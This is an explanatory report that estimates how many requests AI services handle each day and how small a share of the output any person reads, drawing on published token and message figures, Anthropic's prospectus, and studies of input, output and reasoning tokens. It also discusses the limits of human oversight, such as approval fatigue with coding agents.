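# How many requests AI services handle each day, and how few of the outputs any human reads

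## What is being counted, and what counts as reading

Large language models are programs that produce text, code or other data in response to an input. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies run them as services that answer both people and other software. Some of these companies publish their volume in billions of messages a day or quadrillions of tokens a month, but no company publishes how much of the resulting text a person reads. Estimating that requires first choosing a unit, because a message, a request and a token stand for very different amounts of text. It also requires defining reading, because text can appear on a screen without anyone taking it in.

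### One question in a chat app

A *request* (engineers also say *call*) is one submission to a model, such as the one a chat app makes when someone types a question and presses send. The model returns one *output*, which is everything it produces for that request, including text that never appears on a screen.

A request usually contains the app maker's standing instructions to the model as well as the question. Each request is independent, according to *Conversation state* in OpenAI's developer documentation. The model has no memory of the previous exchange, so an app that manages the conversation itself has to send the earlier messages again each time.

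Before the model can use this text, the service cuts it into *tokens*, the units of text or other data that a model processes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. The ratio varies with the language and the model. *Input tokens* are the ones the service gives to the model, and *output tokens* are the ones the model produces. When a request repeats text from an earlier one, the service can often reuse its earlier work at lower cost. The input tokens it reuses are *cached tokens*.

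Many current models also generate reasoning before they answer. These *reasoning tokens* count as output, and OpenAI bills for them as output, but the user sees at most a summary of them. They can make up most of the output. A sample usage record in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. That leaves at most 162 tokens of visible answer, or roughly 120 words, so a person who read every visible word would have read about a seventh of the output. The record is meant to illustrate a data format, so it is a poor guide to the typical question. OpenAI says the amount of reasoning can range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. One of OpenAI's older interfaces can also generate several candidate answers and return only some of them, so the user never sees the rest.

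The model produces tokens one after another, and the service converts them to text as they arrive, which is why answers in chat apps appear a little at a time. The person may read the whole answer, read only the beginning, or have already switched to another tab.

A chat app may also make requests that the person never asked for. Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations can run themselves. Its *Task Models* page describes small model calls that the app makes in the background to title the chat, tag it, suggest follow-up messages, turn the person's message into a web search query and summarise older messages. The person will see the title, but hardly anyone will see the search query. Other chat apps also title their conversations, presumably in a similar way. Because one question can cause several requests, a company that counts messages will publish a smaller number than a company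 that counts requests, for the same use.

### One task for a coding agent

A coding agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, such as a command line and a text editor. The model requests an operation by producing a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names the operation. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model never runs anything itself. Ordinary software carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model.

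In its documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, Anthropic follows the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through this loop. The first request returns a command that runs the project's tests, and three of them fail. The second returns calls to open two files. The third returns an edit to one of the files and a command to run the tests again, and this time they pass. The fourth returns the sentence "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." One instruction led to four requests, and three of the four outputs went to software rather than to the person. The same count applies to Copilot, the coding assistant of the software platform GitHub, since GitHub documents each pass through the loop as one call to the model.

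Bigger jobs take more passes. Anthropic expects a quick question about the files in a folder to need two or three, and a restructuring of existing code to chain dozens of tool calls. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, Bolin (2026) writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of real runs. Bolin also counts everything from the instruction to the closing message as one "turn", while Anthropic and GitHub count each pass as a turn, so the same task might be one turn by Bolin's definition and a hundred by theirs.

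Tool results, such as test reports and file contents, enter the next request as input, and each request includes the conversation history again. If every request adds an equal portion of text, the fiftieth carries fifty portions, and all fifty together carry 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 portions, although only fifty are distinct. Bolin concedes that the data sent grows quadratically, and his team relies on caching to avoid repeating the computation. Caching does not reduce the token count, because OpenAI's usage records include cached tokens in the input total. A total that combines input and output tokens can therefore be enormous even when little of the text is new.

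Most of what a coding agent produces for its user may also sit outside the conversation. Bolin notes that the primary output is often the code the agent writes or edits on the user's machine. The model first generated that code as part of an output, usually inside a tool call, so a person who reads the new lines in the file has read some of that output, and the estimate counts this as reading. Other outputs are much harder to come across. An agent can hand part of a job to a *subagent*, a second loop with its own conversation. In Anthropic's design, the subagent returns only its final response, so the rest of its work doesn't appear in the main agent's conversation.

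### Readers and grades of attention

Requests arrive through four *channels*: a chat app, an AI answer in a search page, a coding agent, and a company's software that calls a model directly. The channel largely determines whether a person is waiting for the answer. Someone typing into a chat app usually is, but when a shop's software sends ten thousand customer reviews to a model overnight for sorting, nobody is waiting, and possibly nobody ever looks at any of the labels.

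An output counts as read if its requester or a reviewer reads it, and it counts once if both do. The *requester*, if there is one, is the person on whose behalf a person or program made the request. A *reviewer* is anyone else who looks at the output, such as a member of the provider's safety staff or a colleague who checks the code. Processing by another program or model does not count as reading. Reviewers cannot be expected to cover everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it often impractical to have a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in a system's decisions as they happen), and gives a chat application with millions of users as an example of a setting where things move too quickly.

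An output counts as *displayed* once it appears on a screen, *read* once a person takes in its words, and *checked* once a person tests whether it is right. The estimate here is for outputs that are read.

The difference between displaying an output and having someone read it is clearest in coding agents, which can ask for permission before they use a tool. After approving enough commands, people stop paying close attention to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) counts this approval fatigue among the obstacles to real oversight. A log of the clicks would contain a human decision on every command, but it would be a poor measure of how many commands people read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that nobody can approve each action once agents run long chains of them, and recommends human decisions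 at defined points, with monitoring and review in batches. This design would presumably leave many individual outputs unread.

People can also read an output without checking it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Those users may have read the whole answer without testing any of it. The paper also cites experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests, which makes it easy to accept code without reading it. So a high read share would not show that people catch a model's mistakes, which the estimate does not measure.

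If a person reads the first paragraph of a long answer and stops, this report counts the output as read, but counts only the words in that paragraph as words read. The share of outputs read is therefore a more generous measure than the share of words read.

### How the unit changes the read share

The *read share* is the fraction of outputs, or of output words, that at least one person reads. It can differ greatly depending on whether outputs or words are counted, as an invented example shows. A developer gives a coding agent one instruction, and the agent makes 50 requests to carry it out. The first 49 outputs average 300 words each of reasoning, commands and code, and the last is a 150-word summary, which the developer reads in full. In a second version, the developer also reads the new code, which takes up 200 words in each of five earlier outputs.

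| Unit | Total | Read, summary only | Read, summary and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with a result that someone reads | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Requests | 50 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12%) |
| Output words | 14,850 | 150 (1%) | 1,150 (8%) |

A developer might reasonably report having read the result, while someone looking at the provider's servers might reasonably report that almost none of the output was read. The total here includes hidden reasoning because the model produced it and it fits the definition of output. Excluding it would raise the share of words that people read, possibly by a lot.

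The mix of users also matters. Suppose the developer who reads only the summary is joined by fifty people who each ask one question in a chat app and read the whole 150-word answer. For simplicity, this leaves out any hidden reasoning in their answers. All 51 instructions now produce a result that someone reads, but people read the output of only 51 of the 100 requests, and 7,650 of the 22,350 output words, or 34%. One person with an agent has halved the share of requests whose output is read, although the other fifty read everything they received. An estimate for a whole service therefore depends heavily on how much of its traffic comes from agents and other software, as well as on how much chat users read.

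### Why the result matters as well as the request

People ask how much anyone reads because some arguments about AI safety treat a person's starting each request as a form of oversight. Control at the start can be useful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses oversight that a person exercises before the system runs, by setting constraints and limits on what it may do. But an ordinary instruction sets few such limits, and it doesn't show the person what came back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that setting a goal, approving a plan and inspecting the finished work give a person different information. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a small error in how the system carries it out. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made an older and more demanding argument, that AI systems would be much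 safer as "tools" than as "agents". Both would calculate which action scores best, but an agent would then carry it out, while a tool would display the calculation so that a person could consider it and use or discard it. Much of the safety in that picture comes from a person considering what the tool displays. Starting the request does not replace that step if the output goes straight to another program or to a screen that nobody looks at.

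### The steps of the estimate

1. Collect the published volumes for each channel, and note whether each figure counts messages, requests or tokens.
2. Convert the volumes into outputs and output words, and separate the words a person could have read from input, repeated input and hidden reasoning.
3. Estimate how much of a chat or search answer the requester reads.
4. Do the same for software and coding agents, where there may be no requester at all and where colleagues may review the work.
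5. Add what the providers' own staff read, and count an output once if the requester has read it too.
6. Weight each channel by its volume and combine the results into a range. If $N_c$ is the number of requests a day on channel $c$ and $r_c$ is the share of their outputs that at least one person reads, the overall read share is

$$R = \frac{\sum_c N_c \, r_c}{\sum_c N_c}$$

To calculate the share of words read, $N_c$ becomes the number of output words on the channel, and $r_c$ becomes the share of those words that someone reads.

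## Published volumes and what each figure covers

OpenAI counts the messages that people send to ChatGPT. Google counts the tokens that its models process, and official bodies in China count tokens for the whole country. Anthropic filed for a public sale of its shares in October 2026 and gave no volume of either kind. The table lists the main figures by date. An "API" (application programming interface) lets a company's software call a model directly, without a chat app. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion. The "Per day" column converts every figure to a daily rate, assuming that per-minute rates hold day and night.

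| Service | Date | Published figure | Per day | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | December 2024 | About 1 billion messages a day | 1 billion messages | Messages that people send, worldwide |
| ChatGPT | July 2025 | Over 2.5 billion messages a day | 2.5 billion messages | The same; over 330 million come from the US |
| ChatGPT | August 2025 | Over 3 billion messages a day | 3 billion messages | The same |
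| ChatGPT | September 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | No message count | People who use ChatGPT in a week |
| Google, all products | May 2024 | 9.7 trillion tokens a month | 0.3 trillion tokens | Tokens processed, with no split between input and output |
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 480 trillion tokens a month | 16 trillion tokens | The same |
| Google, all products | July 2025 | 980 trillion tokens a month | 32 trillion tokens | The same, "across all our surfaces" |
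| Google, all products | October 2025 | Over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month | 43 trillion tokens | The same |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 105 trillion tokens | The same |
| Google, API | Third quarter 2025 | 7 billion tokens a minute | 10 trillion tokens | Google's own models, through direct use by customers |
| Google, API | Fourth quarter 2025 | 10 billion tokens a minute | 14 trillion tokens | The same |
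| Google, API | First quarter 2026 | 16 billion tokens a minute | 23 trillion tokens | Google's own models |
| Google, API | Second quarter 2026 | About 22 billion tokens a minute | 32 trillion tokens | Google's own models |
| Google, API | Third quarter 2026 | 32 billion tokens a minute | 46 trillion tokens | Google's own models |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 6 billion tokens a minute | 9 trillion tokens | Tokens on OpenAI's platform for developers, outside the ChatGPT app |
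| China | March 2026 | 140 trillion tokens a day | 140 trillion tokens | National total, from the National Data Administration |
| China | June 2026 | Over 500 trillion tokens a day | 500 trillion tokens | National total, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

Every figure in the table is the company's or official body's own claim, and none comes from audited accounts. Many are minimums, since companies like to announce a figure when it passes a round number. Companies also decide what to count and when to publish it, so a gap in a series may mean only that the company chose not to publish a figure that month.

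### Messages to ChatGPT

OpenAI (2025) published the July 2025 figure in an announcement about its economic research. The company wrote that over half a billion people used its tools and sent more than 2.5 billion messages a day, including over 330 million from the US. The US share was therefore about 13%.

The figure covers messages that people send, so it should not include ChatGPT's replies. Each message normally gets one answer, so the figure is also a rough count of answers somebody was waiting for, and the closest to one in the table. It undercounts requests because it leaves out the app's background calls. OpenAI's announcement does not define a message, so it is unclear whether a spoken remark or an instruction to an agent counts as one.

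The newest official figure in the table is a count of people. At OpenAI's developer conference on September 29, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman said that 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's live report, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* gives the same number. Estimating messages from it requires an assumption about how much each person uses the app.

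The simplest assumption is that nothing has changed since August 2025. ChatGPT then had 700 million weekly users, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion*, and they sent over 3 billion messages a day. That is about 4.3 messages a day for each weekly user, and the same rate for 1.2 billion people gives

$$3 \text{ billion} \times \frac{1.2}{0.7} \approx 5.1 \text{ billion messages a day.}$$

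The estimate depends on how many users ChatGPT had in July. OpenAI's announcement that month, taken literally, means a little over 500 million people sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or nearly 5 each, which would imply about 6 billion messages a day now. But Digital Watch reported 700 million weekly users by August. If ChatGPT already had about that many in July, each sent only 3.6 messages a day, which scales up to 4.3 billion now. A range of 4.3 to 6 billion is therefore about as precise as the method allows, even if its assumption holds.

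The estimate of 5.1 billion messages a day assumes that use per person has not changed since August 2025, which is a shaky assumption. When Altman gave the figure of 1 billion messages a day in December 2024, ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users, or 3.3 messages a day per weekly user. By August 2025 the average was 4.3. If it kept rising, 5.1 billion is too low. But people who started using ChatGPT in 2026 may use it less than those who started in 2023, which would lower the average.

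Agents cause a different problem for message counts, which used to rise and fall more or less in step with the number of outputs. At the September 2026 conference, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and ask the user to approve sensitive actions, NDTV reported. A person might send a dot one message in the morning, and the dot might make hundreds of requests by the evening. If people come to use ChatGPT this way, the number of outputs could climb steeply while the number of messages stays flat.

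### Google's products

Pichai (2025), chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said on the third-quarter results call that Google was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its "surfaces", up from the 980 trillion it had announced in July. He said the monthly total had grown more than twentyfold in a year. In the industry, "surfaces" means the places where people use a product, so the total presumably covers the AI answers in Google Search, the Gemini chat app, the AI features in email and documents, and much else. Pichai gave no breakdown.

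Google's token total has grown very unevenly. It rose about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 and a little under sevenfold in the year after that. It doubled between the May and July 2025 announcements, then grew by another third by October. More people asking more questions seems unlikely to explain a doubling in two months on its own. A company can also raise its token total a great deal, while the number of answers hardly changes, by switching on a feature for all its search users, moving a product to a model that writes more hidden reasoning, or feeding longer documents into each request.

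Google's Gemini models generated more than 1.5 billion "assets" for advertisements in the third quarter of 2026, or around 16 million a day. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, gave the quarterly total on the results call, according to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*. An asset here may be a headline, a description or a picture. An advertiser starts the campaign but doesn't request each asset in the ordinary sense, and it would be surprising if anyone at the advertiser read every line. The figure also doesn't show how many of the lines shoppers saw.

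Google's earnings remarks give user counts, not request counts, for its AI search features and the Gemini app. In October 2025 Pichai reported over 75 million daily users for AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and over 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. By July 2026, AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). The AI Mode figures don't show growth from 75 million to 1 billion in nine months, because the first is daily and the second is monthly, and a product's monthly count is always at least as large as its daily count. AdExchanger also reports more than 50 billion searches a month that use pictures, videos or documents, about 1.6 billion a day, but gives no figure for how many return model-written text.

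Multiplying Gemini's 950 million monthly users by ChatGPT's rate of 4.3 messages a day per weekly user gives about 4 billion messages a day. This figure is better read as a ceiling, because some monthly users do not open the app in a given week. It holds as a ceiling only if Gemini's weekly users are no more active than ChatGPT's were in 2025, and Google's remarks do not include the data needed to test this.

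### Software that calls the models directly

Google's API series is the most regular in the table. It rises from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to 32 billion a year later, 4.6 times as much, with each quarter between 1.4 and 1.6 times the one before. The newest figure comes from AdExchanger's account of the earnings call, which also describes it as a 40% jump from a few months earlier. The increase from July's "approximately 22 billion" would be nearer 45%, but rounding could explain the difference.

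In October 2025 Pichai said that Google's own models processed 7 billion tokens a minute "via direct API use by our customers". In July 2026 he said "our model APIs" and didn't mention customers. He probably meant the same thing, because his previous sentence was about demand from developers and enterprise customers, but the new wording would also cover calls from Google's own teams if the company had started to include them. It is also unclear whether the per-minute figures are averages or come from busy periods. If they come from busy periods, the daily totals in the table are too high.

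Roughly a quarter of Google's tokens would come from customers' software, and the rest from Google's own products and internal use, if the published total includes the API. The phrase "all our surfaces" suggests that it does. In October 2025 the API handled 7 billion tokens a minute, or about 300 trillion a month, a little under a quarter of the 1.3 quadrillion for all products. The API rate for May 2026 must lie between the first quarter's 16 billion a minute and the second quarter's 22 billion, which makes 22% to 30% of that month's 3.2 quadrillion. If the total excludes the API, Google's real total for May 2026 is nearer 4 quadrillion.

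Pichai said in October 2025 that nearly 150 Google Cloud customers had each processed about 1 trillion tokens over the past 12 months. By July 2026 nearly 500 had passed 1 trillion, and more than 2,000 enterprises had passed 100 billion. A trillion tokens a year is about 2.7 billion a day. If only 1% of those were output and the rest input, the customer would still get back about 20 million words a day, the length of some 200 novels. Some of those words go to the customer's own customers, who may well read the few that each of them receives, but the rest probably go unread.

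The table's figure for OpenAI's API is a year old. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute in its summary of that year's developer conference, along with 4 million developers and over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. Google reported a similar volume, 7 billion tokens a minute, in the same month. If OpenAI's API had grown as fast as Google's since then, it would now handle about 27 billion tokens a minute, but that is a guess based on a competitor's growth. OpenAI reports ChatGPT use in messages and API use in tokens, so outsiders can't tell from its published figures which produces more text.

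### China's total and its jump

China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, reported a national total of 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. The June figure, over 500 trillion a day, comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) carried it in English, in a short item based on a Chinese news report. The June figure is about 3.6 times the March figure, and a year of growth at that pace would multiply the total by more than 160.

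Google's total is the longest series to compare this with. It grew by a factor of about 1.5 each quarter between October 2025 and May 2026, and at that pace China's 140 trillion would have reached about 205 trillion by June. Google's fastest recorded growth was a doubling between May and July 2025, or 43% a month, which would have taken China to about 410 trillion in three months. So if the two Chinese figures measure the same thing, China's total grew faster over those three months than Google's did in its fastest two.

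Some evidence suggests the growth was real. TechNode reports that developers now update their models every four to six weeks, down from about every three months, and that agents add to demand because they repeatedly retrieve information, read context, call tools and process the results. It also reports that Hunyuan 3, a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor, Hunyuan 2. The Hunyuan figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful new model takes users from older ones, and calls that move from one model to another add nothing to a national total.

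Agents make the jump more plausible, because their token use grows faster than the length of the job. The run of 50 requests in the previous section came to 1,275 portions of text, and a run of 95 would come to 4,560, or 3.6 times as many. If agents accounted for all of China's tokens, and their typical job had lengthened from 50 requests to 95 during the spring, the total would have risen from 140 trillion to 500 trillion with no new users or tasks. The number of outputs would have less than doubled. Real traffic is more mixed, and developers trim old conversation to save money, but the example shows that a token total can grow much faster than the number of outputs.

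However, the figures come from two different bodies, and a national total depends on which companies report and what they include. One body might count only the large public model services, while the other adds models that firms run on their own machines, or the calls that a platform makes for its own products. Perhaps only one includes cached tokens, and with agents that difference alone could change the total severalfold. TechNode explains that the figure measures the processing done by models, not the number of users or models, but it does not give a method or mention the 140 trillion figure.

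Both explanations probably contribute, with a wider count responsible for a good part of the rise, since no other series in the table grew so fast for so long. The evidence doesn't settle the question, but figures for both months from one body using one method would. Until those are available, the ratio of the two numbers is a bad measure of growth. A sensible range for China in mid-2026 is from about 200 trillion tokens a day (the March figure carried forward at Google's growth rate) to 500 trillion (the June report's figure).

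### Which figures overlap

Adding up the figures in the table would count some tokens twice. Google's total probably already includes its API tokens, and China's national figures presumably include Tencent and the other Chinese providers.

Sales through other companies are a less obvious source of double counting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude to their own cloud customers, and more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three (Strauss and O'Reilly 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*). A cloud company that reported all the tokens it processed for customers would include Claude's, and Anthropic would count the same tokens if it reported its own total. Google's API series avoids the problem because it covers only Google's own models. The problem would affect every token reported by a service such as OpenRouter, which passes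 its customers' requests on to other providers for processing.

The table has no rows for Microsoft, Amazon, OpenRouter, or the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba, so no sum of its rows would be a world total. Google's figure for May 2026 and the lower Chinese figure for March overlap little, because Google offers few of its services in China. Together they come to about 245 trillion tokens a day, without counting OpenAI or Anthropic. That is about 30,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 English words, a day for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The quantity of new text is far smaller, because most of the tokens are probably input, much of it the same text sent repeatedly, and tokens can also represent pictures and sound.

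### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company submits before selling shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, describe it as the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results.

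Anthropic's IPO prospectus gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token, Strauss and O'Reilly write, although Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token. It also doesn't disclose how much of the computing capacity under contract has arrived or is in use. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists some of the figures it does give, including $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, and reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September.

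This leaves a large gap in any estimate of the world's AI traffic. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI took in $6.7 billion, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited by NDTV. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. These figures can't establish whether Anthropic's API is busier than Google's, because the number of tokens they imply depends almost entirely on the price. If all of the $17.0 billion came from tokens at an average of $1 per million, Anthropic would have processed 17 quadrillion tokens in the quarter, or about 130 billion a minute, four times the rate of Google's API. At an average of $10 per million, it would have processed about 13 billion a minute, well under half of Google's rate. Both prices are invented, and the true average depends on how many tokens are cached, how many are output, which models customers choose,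 and how much of the revenue comes from monthly subscriptions.

Costs are also a poor guide to volume. Anthropic's spending on computing rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, while revenue rose 47%. Strauss and O'Reilly trace the third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, priced well above the company's long-term contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Some of the extra computing spending therefore went on more expensive capacity and some presumably on additional capacity, but an outsider can't separate the two without volume figures.

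Anthropic estimates in the filing that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. Mint adds that these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their own models on Claude's responses. Staff at such a laboratory would have no reason to read more than a sample of the responses.

Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to make leading AI developers report as oil and gas producers do, starting with a common definition of a token. Those producers must report how much they produce, the average price they receive and the average cost of producing a barrel or its equivalent in gas, all by common definitions. Token reporting would need new standards for the AI industry, but existing rules could largely close the other gap Strauss and O'Reilly find, which concerns Anthropic's dealings with the firms that finance it, distribute its models and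 sell it computing power. They think the matter is urgent because other laboratories are preparing to sell shares, and what the SEC accepts from Anthropic will set a precedent.

Tokens are harder to compare across companies than barrels of oil. A barrel is a standard volume, and the oil trade knows how to adjust for quality. The same page can come to more tokens with one company's model than with another's, and a token from a small, cheap model may cost a fraction of one from the largest model. This is largely why Strauss and O'Reilly ask for a common definition, but a definition alone would not make the totals comparable. A company whose customers run long agent jobs would report an enormous volume, mostly earlier conversation processed again, while a company with as many customers asking short questions would report a far smaller one.

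These figures are meant to help investors judge whether Anthropic's spending on computing will earn a return, and volume, revenue and cost per token may be enough for that. Estimating how much of the output people read would require splitting the volume into new input, cached input, hidden reasoning and visible output, and then by channel. Anthropic must already have much of this breakdown, since it charges different prices for input, cached input and output. Investors could use it too, because a cached input token brings in far less money than a new one.

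## From tokens to answers a person could read

Google and the Chinese bodies publish token totals without separating input from output, and only output can count towards what people read. Several studies have measured the two separately on smaller amounts of traffic. In all of them, input made up more than 90% of the tokens, and much of the rest was hidden reasoning and commands to software, so the text that reaches a person is a small part of any token total.

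### Input and output in an average request

The largest of these studies, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic to hundreds of models on OpenRouter, the request-forwarding service. The researchers could see records such as the number of tokens in each request, but not the text. By late 2025 the average request had more than 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, so output made up about 6% of the total. In early 2024 the averages were about 1,500 and 150, and output made up about 9%. Four hundred tokens are about 300 English words, but the average visible answer was shorter because OpenRouter counts hidden reasoning as output.

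Programming accounts for most of the growth in input. Programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens, while other requests stayed fairly short. Programming's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. The 6% figure applies to one mix of traffic at one time, and it will probably fall as coding agents make up more of that mix.

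OpenRouter's traffic is also unusual. Role-play, such as interactive storytelling, makes up about half of the tokens that its open-source models handle. The data include nothing from the ChatGPT app or from the AI answers in Google Search, where people probably send much shorter inputs.

A newer and more detailed set of records gives almost the same output share as OpenRouter's. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) released a year of request records, up to April 2026, from a commercial platform they call CompanyX. Its 6.12 billion requests contained 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.52 trillion output tokens, or about 5,850 input tokens and 412 output tokens per request. Output made up 6.6% of the total. The two studies may partly count the same requests, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Nixon and colleagues think some of CompanyX's heaviest users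 may be services that forward other people's requests, as OpenRouter does.

Outputs averaged 412 tokens, but the median output fell during the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100, while the median input stayed in the thousands. By early 2026, at least half of the outputs were shorter than about 75 words. A person could read that in 20 seconds, but many of these short outputs were presumably commands or labels for other software.

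### Text that the model has already processed

Output makes up a far smaller share of the tokens when the user is a coding agent. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Codex and Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, in their daily work. The agents made 357,161 requests, an average of 8.8 for each instruction from a developer. These requests used 54.9 billion input tokens and produced 186.9 million output tokens, so output was 0.34% of the total.

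This happens because each request includes the conversation so far. The median request in these logs contained about 119,000 tokens that the model had already processed and 875 new ones, and the model produced 214 tokens in reply. *TokTier* (2026) reanalyses the same logs and finds that the median ratio of a request's total input to the part added since the previous request was 155 to 1 for Claude Code and 119 to 1 for Codex.

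Cached tokens made up 95.7% of the input, and much of the remaining 4.3% was old text too. The provider discards its cached work after a while, often while the developer is still reading, thinking or typing, and then has to process the same conversation again. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this reprocessing took 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input. On that basis, only about 1% of the input was new, and the model produced about one token for every three new ones it received. If a person read the whole exchange once, about a quarter of what they read would be the agent's writing. The agent's share of all the tokens processed is nearly a hundred times smaller.

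The 43 developers were not an extreme case. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployment of Claude Code in which the average request had about 480,000 input tokens, and 99.3% of the input came from the cache. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 25 hours to read 480,000 tokens once.

| Traffic | Source | Input tokens per request | Output tokens per request | Output as share of all tokens |
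|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early 2024 | Aubakirova and colleagues | 1,500 | 150 | 9% |
| OpenRouter, late 2025 | Aubakirova and colleagues | Over 6,000 | 400 | 6% |
| CompanyX, April 2025 to April 2026 | Nixon and colleagues | 5,850 | 412 | 6.6% |
| Coding agents, 43 developers | Zhu and colleagues | 154,000 | 520 | 0.34% |
| Claude Code in one enterprise | *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 480,000 | 630 | 0.13% |

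Input length varies far more than output length, by a factor of 320 in the table compared with about four. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026), which compares records from many services, shows a similar spread. Average inputs are 1,000 to 2,300 tokens for chat and about 900 for software calling a model through an API. One coding assistant averages only 5,700, so request length can't be inferred from the label "coding agent" alone.

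### Hidden reasoning and commands to software

Output token counts also overstate how much a person could read. *ServeGen* (2025) measured traffic to DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, and found that the reasoning was about four times as long as the answer on average, or about 80% of the output. The share was smaller in the Codex logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, where reasoning made up 36.8 million of 90.1 million output tokens, or 41%. Claude Code's logs do not report reasoning separately.

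Tool calls, the commands an agent issues, take up much of its remaining output. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divides agents' output into reasoning, tool calls and messages to the user, across five kinds of task and two model families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. With reasoning switched on, Gemma spent 46% to 68% of its output on reasoning and Qwen 29% to 41%. With reasoning switched off, tool calls took 88% to 98% of Gemma's output and 70% to 82% of Qwen's, leaving 2% to 12% of Gemma's and 18% to 30% of Qwen's for messages to the user.

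At DeepSeek-R1's ratio, OpenRouter's average output of 400 tokens would include 80 tokens of answer, or about 60 words. At Codex's ratio, it would include about 240 tokens, or 180 words, some of them in tool calls. OpenRouter's actual average is probably above 60 words, because models that reason handled only a little over half of its tokens. Someone who read every answer but none of the reasoning could still have read less than half of the output words.

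### Images, sound and video

The rule of 0.75 words per token applies only to text, but token totals also include pictures, sound and video that users upload or models generate. Someone who uploads an hour of video and asks for a summary adds many input tokens and gets back a few paragraphs.

Generated images probably account for little of Google's token total. Users had made more than 50 billion images with Nano Banana, Google's image generator, by May 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*. Assuming 1,000 tokens per image, those images would total 50 trillion tokens, less than half of the about 105 trillion that Google was processing each day that month. Even at 10,000 tokens per image, they would equal less than five days of traffic.

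Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Global Times (2026) that producing a short drama with AI can use far more tokens than drafting an article. The national and company totals don't show how many tokens were used for video, and converting any such tokens into words would make the word estimate too high.

### Whether a token total measures activity

When Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, the AI news site The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort, not use or practical value. Its article *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* says the main cause of the growth was probably the move to reasoning models, which do much more internal work even when a user types only "Hi". The article cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. It adds that Google's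 total probably includes image, audio and video processing, which Google does not report separately.

The enterprise that ran Claude Code offers good evidence for the objection. It also ran GLM, a Chinese model, on its own machines for a period, and its developers produced a similar volume of code with each. Claude Code processed 15.31 billion input tokens in its period, 17 times GLM's 900 million. Claude Code also produced four times as many output tokens, which *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* attributes to longer reasoning and repeated rewriting of whole files.

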